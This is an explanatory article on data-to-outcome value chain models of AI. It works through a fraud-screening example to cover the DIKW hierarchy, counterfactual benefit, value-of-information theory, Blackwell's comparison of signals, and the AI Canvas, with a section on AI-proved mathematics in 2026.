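# Models of the AI value chain from data to outcomes, and how far they can judge benefit and risk

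## What a value chain model of AI is and what it is used to judge

A value chain model of AI describes the use of artificial intelligence as a series of steps, each building on the one before. In the version people use to judge benefit and harm, data become information, information becomes insight, insight leads to action, and action changes an outcome. A manager may use such a model to decide whether an AI system is worth its price, and a regulator may use it to find the step at which a system harms someone. The phrase "AI value chain" can also mean the line of organisations that supply, build, sell and use AI systems, and treating the two meanings as one causes much confusion.

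### One payment through five steps

Fraud screening in online shops is an old use of machine learning and is convenient to follow from end to end. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon runs to do this. In its opening example, a customer called "Smith" tries to buy $500 shoes at 3 a.m. on a Monday. The system either passes an order or sends it to a human investigator. The case is even simpler if the retailer can only approve or refuse the payment.

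*Data* are recorded observations that nobody has yet interpreted for a purpose. Here they are past orders, their prices, and what happened afterwards. A model uses them to compute the probability that Smith's order is fraudulent, say 20%. That figure is *information*, meaning data interpreted to answer a question. It is also a prediction, although it concerns a present fact. Smith already is or is not a thief, but the retailer does not know which.

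*Insight* is an appraisal of what the information means for a choice, and 20% means different things for different customers. Butler and colleagues weigh the profit margin, the loss from an undetected fraud, the cost of an investigation, and "friction", which is mainly the future business a retailer loses by wrongly suspecting an honest customer. The example here uses their illustrative margin of 10% and leaves out the cost of an investigation, since a refusal needs none. It also assumes that a wrong refusal costs the retailer $20 in future business if Smith is a new customer and $200 if Smith has shopped there for years.

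| | Smith is honest | Smith is a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +$50 | −$450 |
| Refuse a newcomer | −$20 | $0 |
| Refuse a loyal customer | −$200 | $0 |

Approving the order has an expected result of 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $450, or −$50, whether Smith is a newcomer or a loyal customer. Refusing a newcomer has an expected result of −$16, so the retailer should refuse. Refusing a loyal customer has an expected result of −$160, so the retailer should approve, even though approval also loses money on average. The two choices have equal expected results at a fraud probability of about 13% for the newcomer and 36% for the loyal customer. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) makes the general point that a decision rule depends on both the predicted probability and parameters unrelated to the prediction.

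The *action* is the refused payment. Many fraud systems keep the action separate from the score. *ARMS* (2020) describes a design in which a machine-learning model produces the score, and a separate set of rules uses it to accept the payment, decline it or raise an alert.

The *outcome* comes last and is the change in the world that people care about. The retailer has avoided a $450 loss if Smith was a thief, but has lost a $50 profit and perhaps the customer if he was honest. According to *Enhancing Customer Contact Efficiency with Graph Neural Networks in Credit Card Fraud* (2025), wrongly declined payments undermine customers' trust in their bank and can reduce retention over time. The retailer may never learn whether Smith was honest, because a refused order produces no fraud report.

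### Two chains under one name

The five steps above form a **data-to-outcome chain**, which models AI use as a sequence from data to outcome. An **industry chain** models the organisations that supply, build, sell and use an AI system, and what passes between them. For Smith's shoes, it might include a chip maker, a cloud company that rents out computing power, the firm that trained the fraud model, the retailer and the card network. *The AI Value Chain* (2025), a Bennett Institute for Public Policy background note for a workshop with the OECD, uses "AI value chain" in this second sense and sorts the industry into infrastructure, models and applications.

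Neither chain can replace the other. The industry chain is useful for working out who gets paid, who depends on whom, and who must comply with a law, while the data-to-outcome chain is needed to judge whether anybody ends up better off. For example, every firm in the industry chain can profit from a fraud system that turns away far more good customers than thieves. The two chains are easy to confuse partly because both include data, which are the raw material of a decision in the data-to-outcome chain but goods that one organisation sells or gives to another in the industry chain.

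### How the term travelled from firms to AI

The term "value chain" comes from business strategy. In *Competitive Advantage*, Porter (1985) argued that nobody can understand a firm's advantage over its rivals by looking at the firm as a whole, so he split the firm into the activities it performs. He sorted these into nine categories. Five are primary: bringing in materials, operations, sending out the product, marketing and sales, and after-sales service. The other four support these: procurement, technology development, staff management, and general infrastructure such as finance and legal work. Porter defined value as the amount buyers are willing to pay, and margin as that amount minus the cost of all the activities.

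Porter also gave cautions that later users of the idea often drop. One is that a firm's activities depend on one another. Buying high-quality, precut steel can simplify manufacturing and reduce scrap, so a firm that judged its purchasing department on price alone would misjudge it. Another is that the chain describes one business unit in one industry. Porter thought an industry-wide chain was too broad because it can hide what sets rivals apart. People Express and United, for example, were both airlines but ran their gates, crews and aircraft very differently. Porter called the larger stream from suppliers through the firm to the buyer the "value system", and the industry chain of AI is closer to that than to Porter's value chain.

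Ten years later the idea reached information. Rayport and Sviokla (1995), in *Exploiting the Virtual Value Chain*, objected that the existing model made information a support for value-adding work and never a source of value. They proposed a "virtual" chain of five activities: gathering, organising, selecting, synthesising and distributing information. Miller and Mork (2013), in *From Data to Decisions*, then described a "data value chain" that runs from the capture of data to decision making, so that the chain ends in a choice where Porter's had ended in a sale. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Big Data, Analytics and the Path From Insights to Value* has the rest of the vocabulary, with companies using analytics "to transform information into insight and then action". (The ranking of data below information is older, and belongs to the knowledge hierarchy of information science.)

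*From Data to Knowledge to Action* (2020) sets out a computer science version of the chain, a pipeline from data through predictive models to decision analysis, with card fraud among its examples. Unlike most business versions, it recognizes that the decision may be to wait and collect more information, if the information is worth the cost and the delay.

The industry sense came into use through European law. Lorente (2025), in *Value Creation and Value Capture in AI*, traces it to a 2020 European Commission white paper, after which every draft of the EU's AI Act referred to the AI value chain. Lorente complains that the concept was never developed as carefully as Porter's original. Engler and Renda defined it in 2022 as the organisational process through which an individual AI system is developed and put into use, but Lorente finds that this still does not account for how value arises and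 who ends up with it.

### Output, outcome and what would have happened anyway

An AI system's *output* is whatever the system produces, such as a forecast, a text or a finished task. Developers can test outputs before anyone uses the system, which is one reason published results so often concern them. But an accurate fraud score has no effect if no one acts on it, and the people and rules further down the chain can change the results greatly even when the score stays the same. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, halving the capacity of the human analysts reduced the number of wrongly blocked payments because fewer alerts reached a human, not because the scoring had improved.

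To judge what an AI system contributed, an assessor needs to compare the measured outcome with the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the system. Suppose thieves place 1,000 orders of $500 with the retailer each month. The retailer's old rules refused 600 of them, and a new AI system refuses 700. The system's contribution is the additional 100 refusals, which save $45,000 at $450 each, rather than the $315,000 saved by all 700. If the system also refuses 500 more honest newcomers than the old rules did, the retailer loses $50 of profit and $20 of future business on each, or $35,000 in all, which reduces the monthly gain to $10,000.

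A faster fraud detection system should usually be compared with the protection already in place, rather than with no protection. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) explains that checks at the moment of payment let through much of the fraud because they have to avoid blocking genuine customers. Slower checks look for that fraud after the payment, and human investigators block the card if they confirm it. If the slower checks would have led to a card being blocked after its second fraudulent purchase, preventing the fourth should not count as a benefit of the faster system.

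Good counterfactual figures are scarce. Butler and colleagues plot Amazon's fraud losses with and without part of their method. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covers only losses and omits customers who left because they were wrongly suspected. *PixSim* reports that a search of a Brazilian banking survey and an archive of central bank documents found no figure for the value of fraud prevented before payments settled. It warns that the absolute levels in its simulation are therefore unanchored and probably optimistic.

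Value created also differs from value captured. If the vendor of the new system charges $8,000 a month, it captures most of the $10,000 gain as revenue, and the retailer keeps $2,000. Porter measured value by revenue, which suits a firm studying its own position but is an inadequate measure of benefit. The price includes neither what the retailer keeps nor the trouble caused to the 500 honest people the system turned away. Those people affect the retailer's sums only to the extent that they take their business elsewhere. Revenue is even less useful as a measure where no one pays a market price, as in a charity or a public hospital. For such cases Magretta, in *Competitive Advantage*, a chapter on Porter's ideas, proposes asking whether the organisation uses its resources effectively to meet a specific social objective, and concedes that this is hard to measure.

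### Where a frontier model fits the steps, and where it fits badly

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT. Some of their uses fit the five steps well. *FAA Framework* (2025) explores whether a large language model can do the work of an analyst who investigates flagged card payments. The transaction records are the data. A finding that the payment does not match the customer's habits is information, and an assessment of what that implies for the case is insight. Somebody then blocks or clears the card, and money is saved or lost. The main difference from an ordinary fraud scorer is that one system covers two steps, which makes the source of a mistake harder to find.

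The fit is worse at the first step, because data enter a frontier model at two points. Developers train the model on a vast body of text and other material long before Smith places an order. The user, or the software around the model, then supplies the relevant records at the time of use. Either set of data can be faulty on its own. A well-trained model will go wrong if it receives another customer's history, and a model with the right history may still go wrong if it learned about fraud from tricks that thieves no longer use. Even the much simpler scorer in *PixSim* does worse when the mix of frauds has changed since its training period.

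Using an AI system produces more data, which can feed back into the system, so the chain can become a loop over time. Lorente distinguishes the data used to build a model from the data generated when the system interacts with its surroundings, and suggests that the free release of ChatGPT may have been a very large product test for OpenAI. According to *FAA Framework*, fraud teams also feed the results of their investigations back into detection, as new rules or training data. They examine a random sample of payments too, because a system that learned only from its own alerts might keep missing the frauds it already misses.

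A frontier model also has no single outcome. The model that reviews Smith's order may also be drafting a contract for one person and a phishing message for another. Porter's objection to industry-wide chains therefore applies with more force here, and a workable chain covers one use, by one kind of user, for one kind of decision. Judging the model as a whole then requires adding up the results of many chains, weighted by how often each use occurs, and for most models nobody outside the developer knows those frequencies.

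Agents are also hard to fit into this scheme. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. If an agent refuses the payment, writes to Smith and closes the account, its output is already an action. No person has to step in between the appraisal and the action, and there may be no written rule to inspect. In the design that *ARMS* describes, by contrast, an auditor could read the list of rules to see which scores lead to a refusal. Output and outcome are still distinct for an agent, because closing the account doesn't show whether it belonged to a thief.

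### The order of an assessment

To judge benefit and risk, an assessor has to work in a certain order, because most tasks depend on an earlier one. The assessor first defines the steps, since people who disagree about what counts as insight will also disagree about whether a system supplies any. Next, the assessor estimates the value of the information, which depends on the decisions it changes. The assessor can then work out which steps people should keep and which the AI should perform, and measure each step up to the outcome. Only measured results should be added up across many users or a whole economy. At this point, the assessor uses the industry chain to identify who supplies the system, who keeps the gains and who is responsible for failures. Harm follows the same steps as benefit, so the assessor traces it with the same tools. Finally, the assessor tests whether a chain describes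 the case at all, and may have to return to the definitions if it doesn't.

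## Separating data, information and insight

The first steps of the data-to-outcome chain come from the data-information-knowledge-wisdom (DIKW) hierarchy in information science. Scholars have criticized this hierarchy since at least the 1990s, and some of their objections also apply to the chain. In practice, an assessor may credit an AI system with a step it doesn't reach. For example, a retailer that pays for "insights" and receives fraud scores still has to work out what the scores mean, and anyone who takes the label at face value will overstate the benefit.

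### Ackoff's five categories

Russell Ackoff, a management consultant who had taught at the Wharton School, presented the ranking in a 1988 address and published it a year later as "From Data to Wisdom". Others had linked some of the terms before, but according to Bernstein's *The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis*, Ackoff was the first to combine them all in a single formula.

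Ackoff defines *data* as symbols that represent the properties of objects and events, and they have no value until someone processes them into a usable form. *Information* answers questions that begin with "who", "what", "where", "when" or "how many". A weather station's daily readings are data, and the average temperature for July is information, even if nobody recorded that average. *Knowledge* is know-how, which turns information into instructions and so lets people control a system. Bernstein reads *understanding* as an ability to assess and correct errors, while The Cynefin Company's *Good judgement comes from experience. Experience comes from bad judgement* (2007) describes it as "the appreciation of why". *Wisdom* is the ability to see the long-term consequences of an act and evaluate them against an ideal. Ackoff believed that people would never be able to automate wisdom.

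Ackoff also estimated that the average human mind is 40% data, 30% information, 20% knowledge, 10% understanding and "virtually no wisdom". He doesn't seem to have measured these figures, but they shrink at each level, and later writers drew the levels as a pyramid. Most of them left out understanding. This matters for AI because none of the other four levels covers checking whether a model is right. In a four-level account of Smith's shoe order, the model estimates a 20% chance of fraud (knowledge) and the retailer decides what to do (wisdom), but nobody has the job of checking whether one in five orders with that score is fraudulent.

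Businesses turned the levels into tasks. A typical data value chain consists of collecting data, storing them, analysing them and using the results. Miller and Mork's chain, which runs from data capture to decision making, is one example. This is convenient for managers, who can give each task a budget and a person in charge. But completing a task doesn't always move data up Ackoff's levels, which describe what somebody can do with the result. Storing Smith's order costs money without making it more informative, and an analyst can finish an analysis that doesn't answer anyone's question.

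A version for military command systems avoids this problem by grading quality at each level. The first grade covers the quality of the data, the second whether the information is complete, correct and current, and the third whether the stored assumptions about enemy forces are sound. The fourth, "awareness quality", measures how far people use the data, information and assumptions. It is the closest of the four to insight, and it depends on the people as well as the system.

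### Objections to the hierarchy

Zins (2007) documented 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge by 45 scholars from an international panel of 57. The number does not prove confusion, because 45 people who each define three words will produce 135 definitions even if they agree on everything.

The wording of the definitions is better evidence. In *Knowledge Map of Information Science*, where Zins reproduces them, Paul Sturges describes data as "discrete items of information", which makes data a kind of information rather than its raw material. Yves François Le Coadic reverses Ackoff's order, defining information as recorded knowledge and a datum as information in coded form. Richard Smiraglia places knowledge between data and information. So the panel disagreed about the order of the levels as well as about wording. An assessor can easily deal with this by choosing definitions and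 keeping to them, but can't then compare the results with those of an assessor who chose differently, because one bank may count as "insights" what another counts as alerts.

*The wisdom hierarchy* (Rowley, 2007) compares widely read textbooks and finds that they typically define each level of the hierarchy by the one just below it, but differ more in how they describe the processes that turn each level into the next. This is a serious gap for a value chain, because the chain is a claim about those processes. If researchers can't specify what turns information into insight, they can't measure how often it happens or whether an AI system made it happen more often.

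Martin Frické went further in *The Knowledge Pyramid* (2009) and called the hierarchy unsound. He traced the hierarchy to two old philosophical positions: operationalism, which holds that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it, and inductivism, which holds that general knowledge builds up from particular observations. The weather example shows the problem with inductivism. A thousand daily readings above 50 degrees do not establish that every day is above 50 degrees. Similarly, past orders alone, however many there are, do not establish a rule for scoring Smith's order. The model's builders have to add an assumption, such as that next month's thieves will behave like last month's.

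Observations also depend on prior knowledge. "Data are theory-laden", Birger Hjørland wrote for Zins's panel, and Rafael Capurro called the idea that knowledge is built step by step from data a "fairytale". The retailer's database includes the hour of each purchase because someone suspected that the hour matters, and a payment counts as "fraud" in the records only under some policy about disputed charges. Ilkka Tuomi had already reversed the ranking in 1999, as Eduardo (2026) recounts in *From Data to Wisdom*, arguing that people need knowledge before they can have information, and information before they can have data.

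Another member of the panel, Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, accepted that all data are theory-laden but pointed out that scientists routinely use such data to refute theories. Even if the retailer started recording the hour because it suspected night-time buyers, the records can still show that those buyers are honest. Frické's objection therefore refutes the idea that knowledge grows out of neutral data, but not the distinction between a record, an answer and an appraisal, which is the only part of the hierarchy that the data-to-outcome chain depends on.

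The sequence of steps also holds, as long as the chain describes a single decision. Smith's order reaches the retailer before the score exists, and the score exists before anyone refuses the payment. But the objection does change how an assessor should look for faults. Checking that the records are accurate isn't enough, because a fault in the data may come from someone's earlier judgment about what was worth recording.

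### Eduardo's functions, in any order

Eduardo, whose paper has the same title as Ackoff's, accepts the objection about direction but keeps all five categories. The paper treats them as functions that people and AI systems perform and that can interact in any order. A scientist may begin with a surprising observation, a policymaker with a decision, and a statistician with an existing model. In 2007, The Cynefin Company had already read Ackoff's categories as differing more in purpose than in degree of abstraction.

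Eduardo explains the functions through Bayesian statistics, a method for revising probabilities as observations arrive. Its central formula, without the symbol that Eduardo includes for the choice of model, is

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

Here y is what someone observed and θ is the unknown. The *prior*, p(θ), is the probability of θ before the observation, and the *posterior*, p(θ | y), is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood*, p(y | θ), is the probability of the observation for each possible value of θ.

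Invented figures show how this could produce Smith's score. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 orders are fraudulent, and that 60% of fraudulent orders and 10% of honest ones are for expensive shoes and placed at 3 a.m. Then 24 fraudulent orders and 96 honest ones fit this pattern, so the probability that such an order is fraudulent is 24 out of 120, or 20%.

| Eduardo's function | Bayesian counterpart | In Smith's order | Nearest step in the data-to-outcome chain |
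|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Recorded outcomes | The order, its price and its hour | Data |
| Information | Likelihood, for the order in hand | Such an order is six times as probable from a thief | Information |
| Knowledge | Data model, prior and posterior | 4% before seeing the order, 20% after | Information |
| Understanding | Model checking and criticism | Do 20% of orders with this score prove fraudulent? | Insight |
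| Wisdom | Decision analysis | Which action is justified, and for what goals? | Insight, leading to action |

Eduardo's functions match the stages of the chain only loosely. Eduardo classifies a prediction as Knowledge, while in the chain it is information because it answers a question about a case. "Insight" in the chain covers two of Eduardo's functions, appraising a prediction and judging what to do. Classification within the framework also depends on use. The likelihood counts as Knowledge when it is a general assumption about how thieves shop, and as Information when someone uses it to interpret one order. Eduardo treats this as an example of the functions interacting, not as a conflict.

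Separating Understanding from Knowledge is useful in practice because a correctly calculated score can still be wrong. Suppose the retailer looks back at orders that scored 20% and finds that 40% of them were fraudulent. Smith's score was then too low, and the error changes the decision, because at 40% the retailer should refuse even a loyal customer. The retailer can run this check only on orders it approved. Eduardo adds that Wisdom takes more than picking the action with the best expected result, because someone also has to examine the goals behind the calculation.

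Eduardo's most useful point for AI concerns systems in which one component's output becomes the next one's data. In one example, an AI agent reviews medical claims for an insurer. Software reads a scanned invoice, another component assigns a billing code, and a third compares the price with the allowed amount. A misread word can pass through all three without anyone noticing the error. Eduardo recommends recording where each intermediate output came from and treating it as an observation open to challenge. The paper also recommends keeping the appraisal of an answer separate from the system that generated it, because fluent text can look like a checked conclusion.

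Eduardo's framework is a proposal, and Eduardo is open about its limits. It introduces no new methods, and its three worked examples, on financial risk, health insurance pricing and medical claims, are hypothetical. Eduardo ran no trial comparing assessors who used the five functions with assessors who did not, so nobody knows whether the distinctions help people catch errors. Eduardo also didn't test whether two assessors would sort the same output in the same way, and the disagreements in Zins's panel give some reason to doubt that they would. Because the framework allows any sequence, it makes no prediction about order that a case could prove wrong, as a fixed sequence would.

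### Mathematics in 2026 as a test case

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of the difference between output and understanding than fraud or insurance does, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line and settle whether the output is correct.

AI systems now prove major theorems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 through 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

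Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that AI companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The mathematician William Thurston made a similar point in 1994: "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, also describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding.

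The medallists' argument makes most sense as a claim about how people used to solve problems. A person could hardly settle a famous conjecture without developing ideas that colleagues could then learn, so a solution was good evidence of new understanding. An AI system can produce a solution without anyone learning the ideas behind it, so its solution is much weaker evidence of new understanding.

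There is also a good case against the medallists' view. Papers kept mentioning these problems because mathematicians wanted the answers, and an answer is useful before anyone can explain it. Once a theorem is proved, other people can build on it, and those looking for a counterexample can stop. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A much larger share among the AI results would have supported the medallists, because a counterexample can settle a question without explaining much.

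Some AI proofs also explain why a result is true. Jared Lichtman, who proved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, judged GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to another Erdős problem to be "from The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of the most elegant proofs. And not every mathematician works to gain understanding. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) profiles Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so.

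Tsimerman's motives are weak evidence, because what drives a researcher need not be what makes the research valuable to others. Lichtman's verdict is stronger evidence, since it shows that an AI proof can convey understanding, at least to an expert. But it concerns a single proof, and the figure of 32 counts only outputs. Settling the dispute would require knowing how many of those 32 solutions mathematicians can now explain, teach or reuse. The medallists are right that having a solution is different from understanding it. Whether the large number of solutions harms mathematics is a separate question, which depends partly on what mathematicians want from their subject. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that Tao made a related point at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, arguing that the field needs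 to start asking philosophical questions about its goals and values.

The case also shows that understanding, the category Ackoff's successors dropped, is ambiguous. A computer that checks a proof supplies understanding if the word means finding and correcting errors, as in Bernstein's reading of Ackoff, but not if it means grasping why the theorem holds. Eduardo's definition requires an appraisal that is both "critical and explanatory". For a fraud model the two often go together, because people find out why a model fails by checking it, but a formal proof can be checked without any explanation of why the theorem holds. Bernstein notes that Ackoff wrote from a manager's perspective and did not account for inquiry and discovery, which may be why the hierarchy does not distinguish the two kinds of understanding.

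### A rule for placing an output

An output has no fixed place in the chain, because the same text can settle one person's choice and be useless to somebody else. An assessor should therefore name one user and one choice that this user faces, and put the output at the highest step whose test it passes:

1. It is data if all anyone knows is that the system produced it.
2. It is information if it answers a question the user has and someone has checked it against something other than the system itself.
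3. It is insight if, in addition, the user can tell which option it favours and what finding would reverse that.

An output that takes effect directly, such as an agent closing an account, is already an action, and the assessor has to look separately for the appraisal behind it. *Data, information, evidence, and knowledge* offers a useful list for the check in the second test. This commentary places "evidence" between information and knowledge, and proposes relevance, robustness, repeatability and reproducibility as checkpoints for moving from evidence to knowledge.

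The 20% fraud score is information if the retailer has compared past scores with what happened to the orders. It is only data if the retailer is relying on the vendor's claim that the score is accurate. In either case it is not yet insight, because at 20% the better choice is to refuse a new customer's order but approve a loyal customer's.

In Eduardo's example of the claims agent, an invoice seems to describe a procedure with an allowed reimbursement of $400, but the provider has billed $1,200. Suppose the agent writes that the provider has overcharged by $800. That statement is data until a reviewer finds both the procedure and the amount on the scanned invoice. The $800 difference is then information, but the claim of overcharging is not, because the provider may have billed for three units at $400 each or for another procedure. If the agent points to a line on the invoice that lists three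 units, and the reviewer confirms that the patient received them and that the policy covers them, the reviewer has an insight that supports paying in full. Evidence that the patient received only one unit would reverse that conclusion.

A computer-checked AI proof of a conjecture is information for anyone who wanted to know whether the conjecture is true. It is also insight for a mathematician deciding whether to keep looking for a counterexample, because it favours stopping, and only a fault in the proof or in the theorem's formal statement would reverse that. The proof remains only information for a mathematician deciding whether the same method would work on a related problem, until a person or another AI system explains why it works.

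## Valuing a prediction by the decision it changes

Once an assessor has named a user and a choice, they can work out what a prediction is worth to that user. The usual measure is the *value of information*, which is the expected result of deciding with the information minus the expected result of deciding without it. By this measure, even a perfectly accurate prediction is worth nothing if the user would have made the same choice without it.

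### Howard's clairvoyant

Let x be the action, θ the unknown state of the world, u(x, θ) the payoff, and s a signal about θ, such as a fraud score. Then

value of s = E[ maxₓ E(u(x, θ) | s) ] − maxₓ E(u(x, θ))

where E means the expected value. In the first term, the user sees the signal, picks the best action for it, and averages the results over all the signals that might arrive. In the second, the user has to pick one action without any signal. The difference can't be negative for someone who decides alone and reads the signal correctly, because that person can always ignore it. The price of the signal still has to come off.

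*Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1966, reprinted in 1983) applies this measure to a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its exact cost before bidding would add only 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid lets the company control whether it wins.

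Knowing both would add 29/96, which is more than the two separate values combined. An assessor therefore can't always value two data sources one at a time and add the results. No real forecast can be worth more than the clairvoyant's perfect one, so Howard's company should not pay its accountants more than 1/96 for a better estimate of its cost.

In a follow-up paper in 1967, Howard calculated how often the clairvoyant's information would help the company. Learning its own cost leaves the company worse off 7 times in 32, makes no difference 19 times, and leaves it better off only 6 times. The information is still worth having because the gains are larger than the losses. Counting how often a prediction helps is therefore a poor way to value it.

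### A fraud detector under two sets of payoffs

Suppose that 2% of a retailer's payments are fraudulent and that the payoffs are as follows.

| | Good payment | Fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +3 | −100 |
| Refuse | −5 | 0 |

Of every 1,000 payments, 980 are good and 20 are fraudulent. Approving everything yields 980 × 3 − 20 × 100 = 940, or 0.94 per payment. Refusing everything loses 4.90 per payment, so without further information the retailer should approve every payment.

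A detector now catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the good payments. If the retailer refuses whatever it flags, 1,000 payments turn out like this:

| | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good, approved | 931 | +2,793 |
| Good, refused | 49 | −245 |
| Fraudulent, approved | 4 | −400 |
| Fraudulent, refused | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | +2,148 |

That is 2.148 per payment, so the detector is worth 2.148 − 0.94 = 1.208 per payment. A perfect detector would yield 2.94 and be worth 2.00, so this one provides about 60% of the maximum possible value.

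If refusing a good payment costs 40 instead of 5, perhaps because the customers are loyal and easily offended, the 49 wrong refusals cost 1,960 instead of 245, and the result of following the detector drops to 0.433 per payment. The retailer would earn more by approving everything, at 0.94 per payment, so the detector is worth nothing even though it is as accurate as before.

Only 16 of the 65 flagged payments, about 25%, are fraudulent. If a wrong refusal costs 5, refusing a payment is the better choice when the probability of fraud is above 7.4%, so a flag is enough to justify refusal. If it costs 40, the probability must exceed 30%, and a flag is no longer enough. The detector stops being useful once a wrong refusal costs just under 30.

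### Signals that are better for everyone

Because a detector's value depends on the payoffs, one detector is often better than another for some users and worse for others. Suppose a stricter detector than the one above catches 90% of fraud but flags 15% of good payments. With the original payoffs, it yields 1.564 per payment, compared with 2.148 for the first detector. But if each missed fraud costs 1,000 instead of 100, the stricter detector loses 0.236 per payment and the first loses 1.452.

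The statistician David Blackwell worked out when such a disagreement is impossible. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he called one signal more informative than another if, whatever the decision, a decision-maker can achieve with the first anything they could achieve with the second. His theorem gives a purely statistical test for this. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that signal A is at least as good as signal B for every decision-maker exactly when B is a "garbling" of A, meaning that someone could produce B from A by adding noise or throwing away detail.

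A can't be worse than B, because anyone who has A can generate B and do whatever a user of B would do. The other half of the theorem, that if A is better for everyone then B can be generated from A, is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for cases with two possible states, such as fraudulent and honest. In the abstract of *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with extending the result to signals with finitely many outcomes, and announces a new proof without that restriction. With two states, the comparison depends on the two kinds of error. A detector that misses less fraud than the first one above and also flags fewer good payments is better for every retailer.

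Blackwell's result implies that a vendor who merges strong and weak flags into one can make a detector less valuable to some customers and no more valuable to the others, unless the simpler message is easier to understand. Suppose the first detector could mark its flags as strong or weak. Strong flags catch 60% of all fraud and hit 1% of good payments, while weak flags catch another 20% of fraud and hit another 4% of good payments. When a wrong refusal costs 5, the retailer should refuse both kinds, so the grading adds nothing. When it costs 40, the retailer should refuse only the strong flags, which gains 0.78 per payment, whereas the plain flag was worth nothing.

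### Prediction and judgment

These calculations all depend on somebody knowing whether the loss from a wrong refusal is 5 or 40. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) treats finding this out as work. It regards recent AI as a technology that makes *prediction*, the use of known information to generate new information, cheaper. *Judgment* is the work of discovering u(x, θ), the payoff of each action in each state. In the paper's radiology example, software might report a 66.6% chance that a liver mass is benign and a 33.3% chance that it is malignant, but somebody still has to decide how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

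Their model has two possible states and two actions. The safe action always yields S. The risky action yields either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less, and the decision-maker doesn't know in advance which it yields in each state. Prediction reveals the state, while judgment reveals what the risky action would yield in a given state. Judgment takes time, and the delay reduces the payoff. The quality of judgment can be measured as the share of the payoff that remains, with 1 meaning instant judgment.

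In an invented example, the safe action yields 6, and the risky one yields 10 or 0 with equal probability in each of two equally likely states. Without judgment, the risky action has an expected payoff of 5 in either state, so the decision-maker chooses the safe action and gets 6. Even a perfect prediction of the state adds nothing here, because it doesn't change that choice.

| Quality of judgment | Best result without prediction | Best result with perfect prediction | Value of the prediction |
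|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.92 | 6.21 | 7.36 | 1.15 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

Prediction and judgment are *complements* when improving one makes the other more valuable, and *substitutes* when it makes the other less valuable. In the table they are complements through the middle of the range. A prediction lets people think only about the state that will actually occur, and this helps more as their thinking improves. Near the top, above a quality of about 0.94 with these figures, they become substitutes, because someone who can quickly think through both states has less need to know which one will occur.

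The chapter's introduction describes prediction and judgment as complements "as long as judgment isn't too difficult", while in its formal result, Proposition 2, they are complements only below a certain quality of judgment. The two statements are compatible because the first gives the lower end of the range and the second gives the upper end. In the example, the lower end is 0.75. Below that, thinking isn't worthwhile, so nobody does it and being slightly better at it makes no difference.

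The finding that prediction alone is worthless follows from the assumption that people without judgment hold the same view of the risky action in every state. But a real retailer knows that approving a thief's order is bad. It may not know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer's order, and the fraud example shows how much can depend on that number. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that only people can exercise judgment, which is open to question now that AI systems evaluate options themselves.

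A companion paper by the same economists, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, is more useful for deciding which people a prediction makes more valuable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) divide judgment into spotting hidden opportunities and spotting hidden costs, and find that better prediction substitutes for the first and complements the second. Judgment, like prediction, is valuable when it changes what somebody would otherwise have done. Suppose a retailer refuses large foreign orders by default. A clerk can change that decision only by noticing a reason to accept, such as that the buyer could become a wholesale customer. Once a detector reliably clears the honest orders, the retailer accepts them by default, and the clerk can change the decision only by noticing a reason to refuse, such as a shipping ban.

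### The AI Canvas

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb turned these ideas into the AI Canvas, a one-page form for managers. In *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI* (2018), they fill it in for a company that responds to home security alarms, more than 97% of which are false. The canvas has seven boxes, four about the decision and three about data. The last column of the table below applies it to the fraud detector.

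| Box | Home alarm | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Did an unknown person set off the alarm? | Is the payment fraudulent? |
| Judgment | The cost of responding to a false alarm, against that of ignoring an intruder | The four payoffs, including 5 or 40 for a wrong refusal |
| Action | Send a guard, phone the owner or do nothing | Approve or refuse |
| Outcome | Whether the response turned out to be right | Fraud losses avoided and customers lost |
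| Input data | Movement and images from the home at that moment | The order and the customer's history |
| Training data | Past alarms, each matched with whether there was an intruder | Past payments, each matched with later fraud reports |
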